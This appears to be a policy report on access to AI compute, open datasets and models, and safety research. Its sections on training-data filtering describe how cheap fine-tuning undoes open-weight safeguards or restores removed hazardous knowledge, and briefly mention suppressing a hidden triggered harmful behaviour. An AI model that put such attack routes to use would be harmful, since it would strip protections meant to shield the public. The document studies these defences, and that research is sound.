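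The European Commission now wants up to seven "gigafactories". ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that the smaller sites must eventually have three times as many advanced AI chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory, and the larger ones at least four times as many. The German research ministry expects more than 100,000 chips per site. Private consortia would build and run the sites. EuroHPC and 18 member states would jointly buy computing time for startups, established companies, universities and public bodies.

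The advertised budget for the EU's AI gigafactories is €30 billion, of which €20 billion is supposed to come from private investors and €10 billion from the EU and national governments. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that in the first phase the EU could give up to €100 million to each of four smaller sites and up to €200 million to each of three larger ones, for a maximum of €1 billion. The second phase would add €4 billion. Only the first €1 billion is available, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, because the rest depends on an EU budget that politicians have yet to agree.

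The project is also late. When the Commission asked for informal expressions of interest, it expected four or five proposals and received 77. It opened the formal competition in July 2026 but had received no bids by late October, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The deadline has moved from 12 November to 3 December for larger sites and to 4 February 2027 for smaller ones, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told reporters that the delay was very regrettable. She said that member states had asked for it so that they could arrange funding and contracts, and that she hoped projects could start within a year.

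Industry experts quoted by Fakti.bg doubted that many European companies wanted to rent chips to train their own models. The tender requires each site to divide its capacity equally between training models and running them, but the experts put current demand at about 30 per cent for training and 70 per cent for running. If they are right, cheap compute alone won't produce many new developers. A firm that lacks data, experienced staff or customers has little reason to train a model even when chips are available.

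The UK's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation. The government planned to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030.

India has focused more on renting chips to startups and researchers at a subsidised price. Its government reported in late 2025 that the IndiaAI Mission offered about 38,000 chips at around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. Private suppliers own the chips, and more have applied to join. Financial Express' *UrsaCompute commits $300 million to NVIDIA Blackwell infrastructure under IndiaAI Mission* reports that one supplier with provisional approval has promised 2,888 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The mission's budget for all its work is 103.7 billion rupees, or somewhat over $1 billion.

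California's programme is at an earlier stage than the others. SB 53, a state law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, created a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and gave it until January 2027 to report. The law left funding to a later budget.

### Pooled capacity and company credits

National Compute, a private company, says it can widen access by pooling computing capacity that other companies already own. It launched its "grid" publicly in October 2026. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, drawing on a Politico report, says that customers can buy small amounts of compute, reserve capacity for a large project, or connect their own machines. They pay only for what they use. The company's backers include chip makers, cloud providers and universities.

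Anjney Midha, one of the grid's founders, wants thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and argues that this requires lower barriers to entry and more access to compute. Pooling could help small customers who can't sign the long contracts that cloud providers prefer. But the grid's customers still pay for compute, and pooling doesn't produce new chips.

National Compute aims to assemble 2 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and says it has 750 megawatts "allocated". If each H100 chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 750 megawatts would run 500,000 of them, somewhat under a third of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But "allocated" could mean anything from a signed agreement to a working machine, and Antena 3 doesn't say how much capacity customers are using.

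The company also promised $100 million of computing credits to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that applies AI to science. The White House later announced a much larger set of pledges. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists eleven companies, led by Nvidia with $1 billion and AMD with $500 million. The list doesn't include National Compute, but it does include $100 million from a company called AMP, which may be the same pledge.

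At $2 to $4 per H100-hour, roughly the price range in late 2026, $2.4 billion would buy 600 million to 1.2 billion chip-hours, enough for about two or three training runs the size of Grok 4's. The real amount could be far smaller. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* points out that the pledges include software and access to models, and that the White House did not say how companies had valued the pledges or when they would deliver them. The credits are also for scientific work. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the 278 winning teams are working on problems such as chip design, mineral extraction and fusion energy. Most of them will use AI in their own fields, so the programme creates few new AI developers.

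### How far does the compute go?

The table compares these programmes with the estimate for Grok 4. The annual figures assume that every chip runs all year, which no real machine achieves.

| Source of compute | Chip-hours | Compared with Grok 4 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample NAIRR request | 75,000 | 0.02% | Example given to applicants |
| Voltage Park's gift to NAIRR | 1 million | 0.3% | Announced in 2025 |
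| NAIRR's H100-class chips | 12 million a year | 3% | In use, shared with other programmes |
| UrsaCompute's chips for IndiaAI | 25 million a year | 7% | Promised |
| National Compute's $100 million of credits | 25–50 million | 7–14% | Promised |
| Isambard-AI | 48 million a year | 13% | In use |
| One EU gigafactory with 100,000 chips | 876 million a year | 245% | Promised |

The chips differ in speed, so the comparison is rough. Michael and Middelkoop's sample includes work on A100s, which took about twice as long as H100s to train the same model. The Blackwell chips promised to India are more than twice as fast as H100s. The information about Voltage Park's gift comes from the cloud company itself, in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025).

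NAIRR's total comes from the 1,360 H100-class chips that Dahan and colleagues listed. Running constantly, these chips would take thirty years to supply as many chip-hours as Grok 4's training used. They are spread across five sites, so nobody could use them all for a single run. If they were all reserved for NAIRR and it supported 300 projects a year, roughly its average so far, each project would get about 40,000 chip-hours. The sample requests are therefore probably a fair guide to the size of a large award.

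Even if all 75,000 hours in the sample request were on H100s, they would provide only about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, a third of what OpenAI reported using to train GPT-3 in 2020. A team could use that to train a small language model, or a specialised model for medical images, for example, if it got most things right the first time. Several attempts at a larger model would take a substantial share of a national machine.

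Awards of this size are more useful to people who adapt existing models or study them. Fine-tuning often takes hundreds or thousands of chip-hours, and many safety tests take fewer. The beginners' track may be enough for a first experiment. National Compute offers each public-sector user $100 in credits, but that would pay for only a day or two on one H100.

A completed gigafactory could in theory support frontier training. If one developer used half its chips for training, it could match the chip-hours used to train Grok 4 in about ten months. But public bodies would be buying time for many users, not one startup. Successful bidders have up to 18 months after signing a contract to begin operating, so the first sites may not open until late 2028. By then Grok 4 will be more than three years old, and the leading developers will probably be training much larger models.

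### How much of it goes to safety?

Public compute could help safety research without helping anybody build a competing model. One of NAIRR's four main goals is to advance "AI interpretability, security, and trust", and its suggested projects include testing existing models. But NSF's announcement doesn't break down the 800 projects by subject, so it doesn't show how many are safety research. Sorting them by the official research categories wouldn't show this either, because one category combines interpretability and security with AI methods for scientific discovery.

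The pilot publishes each project's title, summary and allocated resources, so a researcher could identify the safety projects and add up their compute to get a reasonable estimate of the total. Counting projects alone might mislead, since testing a model can take far less compute than training one.

Some funders offer compute specifically for safety work. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which offered grants of up to £1 million and cloud computing from Amazon for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Such grants give more direct support than general subsidies do to the claim that wider access helps safety research, because the funder chooses the subject.

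General programmes attach few safety conditions to their compute. NAIRR's six published review criteria for research cover a project's fit with the programme, readiness, feasibility, need for resources, team and budget of hours, but not the harm a model might cause. The European Commission said that technologies developed at the gigafactories would comply with EU standards on safety, security, ethics and data protection, according to Avcioglu (2026, *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*). That commitment may add little for companies that already have to follow EU law, unless EuroHPC checks compliance before granting time.

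NAIRR's rule that results must be open has mixed effects on safety. It lets other researchers check and use findings, but publishing everything from work on dangerous capabilities could help people who would misuse it. This risk is limited at the scale of a normal award, and a programme could handle it by allowing exceptions for hazardous results.

National Compute has added a testing service called "Grid Defense" to its grid. Government agencies can use it to set tests for AI models, and keeping the tests confidential makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them. An AI agent called Marshall runs the tests and sends anonymised results to researchers. The service could give agencies useful evidence about the models they buy, but developers still decide whether to release a model after testing, and the company running the service profits when they use more compute.

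Safety work may need knowledge and training more than it needs compute. Voltage Park cites a survey in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index in which 51 per cent of organisations named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI measures, and 45 per cent named limited resources or budgets. The survey covered organisations in general, and a laboratory studying large models may be much shorter of chips than most of them. The result still gives some support to NSF's decision to spend its hub money on staff and teaching.

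NSF says the NAIRR pilot has demonstrated its impact, but the figures in its announcement cover only the number of projects, participants and partners. They show that people wanted the compute, but not what the recipients discovered or whether they would have managed without help. NSF has asked the operations centre to define measures of success and plans to review the centre's performance after two years. A good evaluation would compare applicants who narrowly won an allocation with those who narrowly missed one. For safety projects, it would also check whether recipients found faults that developers had overlooked, and whether the developers fixed them.

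## What can newcomers build from open datasets and other developers' models?

Newcomers need training data as well as computing time. Published datasets now hold enough text for a non-profit to train a competent language model from scratch for a few million dollars, and a newcomer who starts from another developer's model can spend far less. Neither approach produces a frontier model, and they differ in the control they give over safety. A developer who trains from scratch can choose what to leave out of the training data, while one who adapts an existing model has to work around what it has already learned.

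### Why training data is a barrier

Most developers take their training text from the public web, and much of it is under copyright. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of websites blocking AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) rose sharply in mid-2023. Companies that had already collected those pages could keep their copies, so the blocks hurt later developers most.

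Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying the people who wrote a training set, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Developers who don't pay face lawsuits that could cost them as much. Publishing a dataset adds to the risk because copyright holders can see what is in it, while a company that keeps its data secret is harder to challenge. Copyright holders have already forced takedowns of the Pile, an earlier open dataset.

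Raw text also needs a lot of work before it is fit for training. Kandpal's team removed garbled scans, toxic passages, email addresses and phone numbers, then deleted near-duplicates. It also checked licences by hand, verifying the 1,000 largest web domains and choosing more than 2,000 YouTube channels, from which it transcribed 470,000 hours of speech.

Developers must then decide how much of each source to use. Kandpal's team did this by training a separate small model on each of the larger sources and comparing the results. A common rule, which *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies to a range of open models, gives the compute for such a run:

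training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Each test model had 1.7 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 28 billion tokens. This took about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or some 200 hours on one H100 at 40 per cent utilisation. That is little compute for one source, but a developer has to repeat the process for every source and know how to interpret the scores. Someone who downloads a finished mixture benefits from that work without having to do it.

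### What the open datasets supply

| Dataset | Size | Contents | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes | 30 sources, mostly English: papers, code, books, government records | Every document meant to be in the public domain or under an open licence |
| Common Corpus | 7.4 terabytes | Similar material in more languages | Open licences, but some documents lack a record of theirs |
| FineWeb | About 15 trillion tokens at its 2024 launch | Filtered web pages | ODC-By, for the collection only |
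| Dolma 3, used for Olmo | 9 trillion tokens, from which Ai2 chose about 6 trillion | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | Earlier Dolma used ODC-By, for the collection only |

ODC-By lets anyone reuse a collection if they credit its makers, but it doesn't cover the documents inside, whose copyright stays with their writers. A startup that trains on FineWeb therefore saves the cost of collecting and cleaning the pages but still takes on the legal risk. The Common Pile reduces that risk but can't remove it, because people often repost copyrighted work under a false licence. Kandpal and colleagues excluded several sources for this reason, including OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work that Common Corpus draws on.

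Text with clear rights is also much scarcer than text without them. To test the Common Pile, Kandpal's team trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The shorter run had to go through some sources about six times, and the longer one went through some of them 16 times. Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size, on 36 trillion tokens.

The shorter run needed about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or 30,000 H100-hours, which would fit within the sample NAIRR request. The resulting model beat others of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests. It was strong on academic knowledge and code but weak on everyday common sense, perhaps because the Common Pile contains few personal blogs, tutorials and hobby pages. Qwen3 8B did better on most tests. So a university group can already train a useful small model on text it has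 permission to use, but it would run short of such text well before matching the training of a current commercial model.

### Olmo and Apertus

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released Olmo 3 in November 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is 1.4 million chip-hours, or about ten and a half days on all of Isambard-AI. Pretraining used about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by the rule above, and Grok 4 used roughly 450 times as much.

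The $2.75 million excludes the cost of most of the research. Ettinger and colleagues explain that they spent the 56 days applying a recipe they had already settled on, and that new ideas could have extended the schedule substantially. Experiments can cost several times as much as the final run, so a newcomer without a recipe should expect a much larger bill. But Ai2 published the recipe, so the next developer can start from it.

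Apertus came out two months before Olmo 3. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre on Alps, a public machine. They trained the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages. They also removed pages from sites that had opted out of AI crawling, including those collected before the opt-out. The table compares an updated Olmo with Apertus and Qwen 3, an open-weight model whose training data Alibaba keeps secret. The scores come from Ettinger and colleagues, and the compute estimates use the rule above.

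| | Olmo 3.1 Think | Apertus Instruct | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 billion | 70 billion | 32 billion |
| Pretraining FLOP | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 70.2 | 88.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 27.9 | 67.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 0.1 | 70.9 |

Apertus used nearly six times as much pretraining compute as Olmo and did far worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Ai2 trained this version of Olmo to reason at length before answering, and Apertus wasn't trained to do this. English-language tests also don't measure how well Apertus handles its other languages. Even so, the gap suggests that newcomers need good methods for the later stages of training as much as they need data. Ai2 has published its methods for those stages too, including the examples it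 used for reinforcement learning.

Neither model was at the frontier when it was released, and training Grok 4 took about 80 times as much compute as training Apertus. These models appeal to researchers because outsiders can examine how they were made. Ai2 released Olmo's training text, code, logs and intermediate versions, so a researcher can trace the model's reasoning back to the documents that may have influenced it. It also published a sample of 150 billion tokens for people who can't afford to use the full set. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) presents five smaller models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, for studying how models learn on modest compute.

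### Does control over training data make a model safer?

Several hundred steps of further training are usually enough to undo the safeguards a developer adds to an open-weight model at the end of training. (A step is one update of the weights after the model processes a batch of text.) In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), mostly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried removing hazardous text from the data before training instead. They reasoned that knowledge a model had never acquired would be harder to bring back.

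The team worked with biology that relates to dangerous pathogens but is fairly harmless in itself. They had another model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then used a simple program to flag every training document that contained at least two of those terms. About 92 per cent of the documents were not flagged and stayed in. The stricter of two approaches deleted every flagged document. The looser one did the same for most of training, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones.

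The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered text and some without. The classifier used only 0.83 per cent of the FLOP needed for training, but filtering took a larger share of chip time. A full run of the filter occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,900 chip-hours. Training one of the models would take around 16,000 chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, so filtering added about 18 per cent. At late-2026 rental prices, the filtering would cost only $6,000 to $12,000. The percentage would be lower for a larger model trained on the same text, and one filtered dataset can be used to train several models.

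The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the hazardous topics, they scored close to chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice version of the hazardous-topic test, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone.

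They then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. More important for honest newcomers, the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge after harmless training on Wikipedia articles. The leading alternative, circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics, soon stopped working under the same training.

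Filtering did not help when the facts were in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped someone who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The team notes that a person who can look up the right passage may not need the model. A capable model could still help by explaining the passage or combining it with others, which multiple-choice questions don't measure. The models in this experiment were also much weaker than commercial ones of the same size.

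The experiment is good evidence that wider access helps safety research. The team used an open dataset, the published design of an earlier open model, chips donated by a cloud company and time on the UK's Isambard cluster. The comparison required training the same model on different data, which the team couldn't have done through an API or with open weights alone.

### Later work on filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which spares the harmless parts of a document that mentions a forbidden subject. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents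 was much less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both methods worked better on larger models.

Rathi and Radford also tested the common objection that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The best token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary questions. Models trained on document-filtered text learned the distinction poorly and refused many harmless requests. But a token-filtered model that knows nothing about medicine can't easily tell one branch from another, so a developer would have trouble getting it to discuss neurology while refusing questions about infectious disease.

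They found that document filtering, the kind O'Brien's team used, resisted retraining less well than token filtering. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a leading method for removing knowledge from a trained model, while undoing the best form of token filtering took 13 times as many. The two studies used different models and attacks, so it isn't clear how much of the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* would carry over to other models and attacks.

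In the other follow-up, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the larger models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Most of the decline was in one family, the retroviruses. Retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost ability and cost at most about $80, even for the largest model.

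Maiwald and colleagues also calculated that one of the retraining attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would take about ten hours on an H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and cost around $50. So although filtering resists retraining ten times better than earlier methods, the attack is still cheap. An attacker would also need some skill and suitable text, and O'Brien's team expects the text to be the harder part. The benchmark the team borrowed and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering seems to protect well against accidents and casual misuse, but poorly against a capable group that already has the data.

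Filtering training data works less well against bad behaviour than against specific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another team had trained on text without toxic content were not consistently harder to corrupt. They suspect that a model needs precise facts to give advice on pathogens but can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text. *No Safe Dose* (2026) similarly reports that image generators trained only on pictures a filter had passed as safe still produced unsafe ones, at a rate of 23.1 per cent when the training pictures came from the real web. Further training on safe pictures raised the rate.

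Open datasets let newcomers build safer models, but don't oblige them to use these methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, notes that curating data takes substantial compute, large datasets and access to the training process, and that a firm adapting someone else's model has none of these. Newcomers who train from scratch may have other priorities. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed duplicates, personal information and sexual content from its training text, but left filters for individual harms to future models. Established companies also say they filter, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed or how it had checked the result.

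### What an API, open weights and a fully open model allow

Most newcomers start from a finished model. What they can do with it depends on how much its developer has released.

| | API | Open weights | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a newcomer can inspect | Answers, and sometimes their probabilities | The model's inner workings as well | Training text, code and earlier versions as well |
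| What a newcomer can change | Prompts, surrounding software, and any fine-tuning the supplier offers | The weights and all the filters | The training data or method too, given enough compute |
| Who runs the safeguards | Mostly the supplier | The newcomer | The newcomer |
| If the supplier withdraws | The product stops working | Existing copies still work | Existing copies still work, and others can repeat the training |

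When a newcomer builds on an API, the supplier's filters and monitoring stay in place however the newcomer designs the product. Rathi and Radford note that people keep finding easy ways around them, but the supplier can repair these safeguards for every customer at once.

The only safeguard a newcomer gets with open weights is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, which is fragile. *DataShield* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can damage it unintentionally. After fine-tuning, attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, succeeded 83.5 per cent of the time in one case and 21.5 per cent in another, so the effect depends heavily on the model and the data. Removing the riskiest fifth of the examples before fine-tuning helped, but some models still ended up much less safe than they had been originally. A newcomer who adapts a safe model therefore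 can't assume that the result is safe, and should repeat the safety tests after every round of fine-tuning.

Adapting a model can be very cheap. Ai2's DR Tulu 2, released in December 2026, is a small agent (4 billion parameters) that searches for information and writes up what it finds. According to the news site HeadTopics (2026), Ai2 built it by further training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, and an earlier version had cost about $5,000 per training run in search fees alone. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* explains how training the new agent in simulated search environments removed that expense. Ai2 calls the agent fully open and has published its own data and code. But Alibaba doesn't publish its training data, so nobody outside the company can check what the underlying model learned before Ai2 adapted it.

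The largest open-weight models are expensive even to run. Inkling, which the startup Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters and a licence that allows almost any use. According to an article from The Register reposted by SoylentNews (2026), it needs sixteen H200 chips at full precision, or eight in a compressed version. At $5 an hour per chip, running the full version continuously would cost about $58,000 a month. A university could rent the chips for a few days to study the model, but a small firm would probably pay someone else to host it, and would then depend on a supplier again.

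Some newcomers still train large models. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* (2026) describes Arcee AI, which bet much of its remaining cash on a 33-day pretraining run and released the result for others to download. Nvidia has helped most of Arcee's American rivals, investing large sums in Thinking Machines, Poolside and Reflection AI. Reflection AI raised more than $2 billion before releasing any model. In August 2026, Mint judged that Chinese open-weight models were still better than American ones.

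### Should frontier companies release small "analog" models?

Safety researchers outside the leading companies can learn little about the best closed models through an API, and open models may differ from them in ways that matter. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring any company that releases a frontier model to also publish a much smaller "analog", trained on the same data and then on the large model's answers. Researchers could study the analog's internals and apply what they learned to the original.

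The analog would have between 0.5 and 5 per cent as many parameters as the frontier model. For a model the size of Inkling, that means 5 to 49 billion. Within one to three months, the company would publish the analog's weights, its training scripts and a general description of the data. The licence would let anyone study and modify the weights. The company would first have to check that the analog didn't help people misuse the larger model. The scheme would be voluntary for a year and compulsory after that.

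Upadhyay and colleagues, who work for the AI company Martian, estimate the cost for an analog with 8 billion parameters:

| Step | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 5,700 | $70,053 |
| Training on the large model's answers | 1,000 | $12,290 |
| Safety training | 700 | $8,603 |
| Hosting for three years | – | $1,813 |
| Total | 7,400 | $92,759 |

The first line is much too low for the analog the proposal describes. On H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, 5,700 chip-hours provide about 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, enough to train a model of that size on some 170 billion tokens. Under the proposal, the analog would be trained on the same data as the frontier model, which would run to many trillions of tokens. Qwen3 8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and *ÜberWeb* estimates that this took 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about 200 times what 5,700 chip-hours provide. The same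 training would need 1.2 million chip-hours, or roughly $2.5 million to $5 million at $2 to $4 each. A company that spends $700 million on a final training run could still afford it. A newcomer that had only just crossed the threshold for a frontier model might find it harder to afford, particularly if it had to produce a new analog for every release.

The stronger doubt is whether findings from a small model hold for a large one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers suppressed a hidden harmful behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters, then transferred the adjustment to models three and six times as large. The trigger had produced the behaviour almost every time, and afterwards produced it less than 5 per cent of the time. Another team transferred adjustments from a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. An analog, however, would have to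 stand in for a model 20 to 200 times its size. If the most serious safety problems appear only in systems near human level, as Anthropic's founders suspected, a small analog might not have them.

The proposal would also help competitors. Upadhyay and colleagues consider this an advantage, since startups would get a good small model to build on. The company releasing the analog would in effect be distilling its own model for rivals, though the analog would be too small to replace the original. Researchers couldn't use the analog to repeat an experiment like *Deep Ignorance*, which requires filtering the training data and retraining, because they would have only a general description of that data. In a sensible pilot, a few companies would release analogs privately and then check how many of the faults found in the small models also appeared in the large ones.

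### Dependence on the supplier

A newcomer who builds on another company's model has to accept that company's terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their models' answers to develop competing models. A startup can sell an app that runs on Claude, but it breaks the contract if it trains its own model on Claude's answers. The legal position of models trained on such answers is also unsettled, so Kandpal's team left all model-written text out of the Common Pile as a precaution. Open-weight licences can be more permissive, and Inkling's does not forbid using the model's answers to develop competing models.

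A developer can lose access to another company's model after a change of owner. Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, offers its users models from several companies. After SpaceX, which also owns the developer of Grok, bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, with 12 November as the proposed date. A product with several suppliers can survive such a loss, although its users have fewer models to choose from. The risk is much greater for a startup that relies on one company's model, and it may hesitate to accept a buyer or launch a feature that its supplier dislikes.

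Suppliers also decide who gets the strongest models, and in 2026 they became more selective. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra in September to a limited set of organisations. It then opened the model more widely, but the public version refuses advanced cyber security requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Google also restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced at the end of that month. These limits may well prevent attacks, but they also mean that a new security company can't offer its customers the best available defence unless OpenAI approves it, and that outside researchers can't look for faults in capabilities they aren't allowed to use. Public compute wouldn't solve either problem, because the company and the researchers would still need the supplier's permission.

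Developers in poorer countries depend on foreign suppliers even more. African safety researchers mostly work with models from American, European and Chinese companies, according to an essay from Brookings, a US think tank. Sienka Dounia, one of those researchers, said developers were often sceptical when he asked for access. Companies can also become less open over time, as OpenAI and Mistral have.

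Open weights are less useful to people who lack the hardware to run them. The essay cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for AI competitions, in which only 1 per cent had graphics chips on site and another 4 per cent paid for them in the cloud. Most of those who paid could afford no more than $1,000 a month, which bought about two hours a day on an older chip. The other 95 per cent used ordinary laptops or free online services with tight limits. Prices have since fallen, and $1,000 would now rent an H100 for 250 to 500 hours. That is enough to fine-tune a small model, if the developer has the money, steady power and a good internet connection.

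The Brookings essay suggests that African researchers specialise in testing that the big developers neglect, such as how models behave in African languages. Most safety testing is in English, so a model might give dangerous help in another language without anyone noticing. Researchers who could reliably find such faults would have something to offer in return for access. The developers would still decide whether to grant it. The essay concludes that open access alone can't secure African countries a meaningful role in AI safety, and recommends that they also negotiate for access in agreements with the leading AI countries.

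## Does cheaper computing power lead developers to spend more on safety?

A developer that gets cheaper chips can use them to make its AI systems safer, more capable, or both. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, used an economic model to study how developers would divide the extra compute and how their rivals would respond. The answer depends mainly on how much harder it is to make more capable systems safe.

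### How the model works

In the model, several developers race to build a powerful and possibly dangerous AI system. Each buys compute at a price per unit and divides it between performance and safety. The compute it puts into performance, *X*<sub>p</sub>, determines how well its system performs:

*p* = *B* × *X*<sub>p</sub><sup>*β*</sup>

*B* measures how well the developer turns compute into performance, and *β* measures how quickly performance grows as the developer adds compute. If *β* is 0.5, doubling performance takes four times the compute.

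Safety depends on the compute the developer puts into it, *X*<sub>s</sub>, and on the system's performance:

*s* = *A* × *X*<sub>s</sub><sup>*α*</sup> × *p*<sup>−*θ*</sup>

Here *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so an *s* of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80 per cent chance. *A* and *α* serve the same purpose for safety as *B* and *β* do for performance. *θ* is the strength of the trade-off between safety and performance. When *θ* is 0, better performance doesn't affect safety, and when *θ* is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster. *θ* can also be negative, if capable systems tend to be safe ones. Jensen and colleagues suggest that this may be true of self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that wasn't both capable and safe.

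A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer loses *d*. Each developer therefore weighs its chance of winning safely against its expected loss from a disaster and the cost of its compute. If two identical developers each have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, there is a 64 per cent chance that neither causes one, so each has a 32 per cent chance of collecting the prize.

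A developer that improves its performance takes some of the chance of winning from its rivals, who also share the harm if its system causes a disaster. This gives developers a reason to take too much risk. Jensen and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices where no developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a developer multiplies both of its inputs by *c*. The extra safety compute multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by *c*<sup>*α*</sup>. Performance also rises by a factor of *c*<sup>*β*</sup>, which multiplies the odds by *c*<sup>−*θβ*</sup>. The combined effect is:

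new *s* = *c*<sup>*α* − *θβ*</sup> × old *s*

The odds improve only if *α* is greater than *θβ*, that is, if *θ* is below *α*/*β*. Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold when they solved the full model for identical developers. Cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely when *θ* is below this threshold and more likely when it is above.

The table uses an example where *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and each developer starts with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. The second column shows only how safety scales when a developer doubles both inputs, which isn't an equilibrium because developers would also change how they divide their compute. The last three columns give the solution to the full game for two developers when the price of compute halves, assuming that either can cause a disaster and that they lose only the prize if one happens (*d* = 0).

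| *θ* | Chance of avoiding disaster if both inputs double | Chance in equilibrium at half price | Safety compute in equilibrium | Performance compute in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 82% | 1.9 times as much | 2.2 times as much |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 2 times as much | 2 times as much |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 2.1 times as much | 1.5 times as much |

When *θ* is 2, the developers spend about 3 per cent more on safety than before, but their systems become slightly more dangerous. When *θ* is 0.5, they spend about 5 per cent less on safety and their systems become safer. Safety spending is therefore a poor measure of whether a subsidy has worked.

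The equilibrium changes are also small, at one or two percentage points for a halving of the price. As systems become more dangerous, each developer has more to gain from safety compute and less from performance, which offsets some of the damage. The exact figures depend on the value of *d*.

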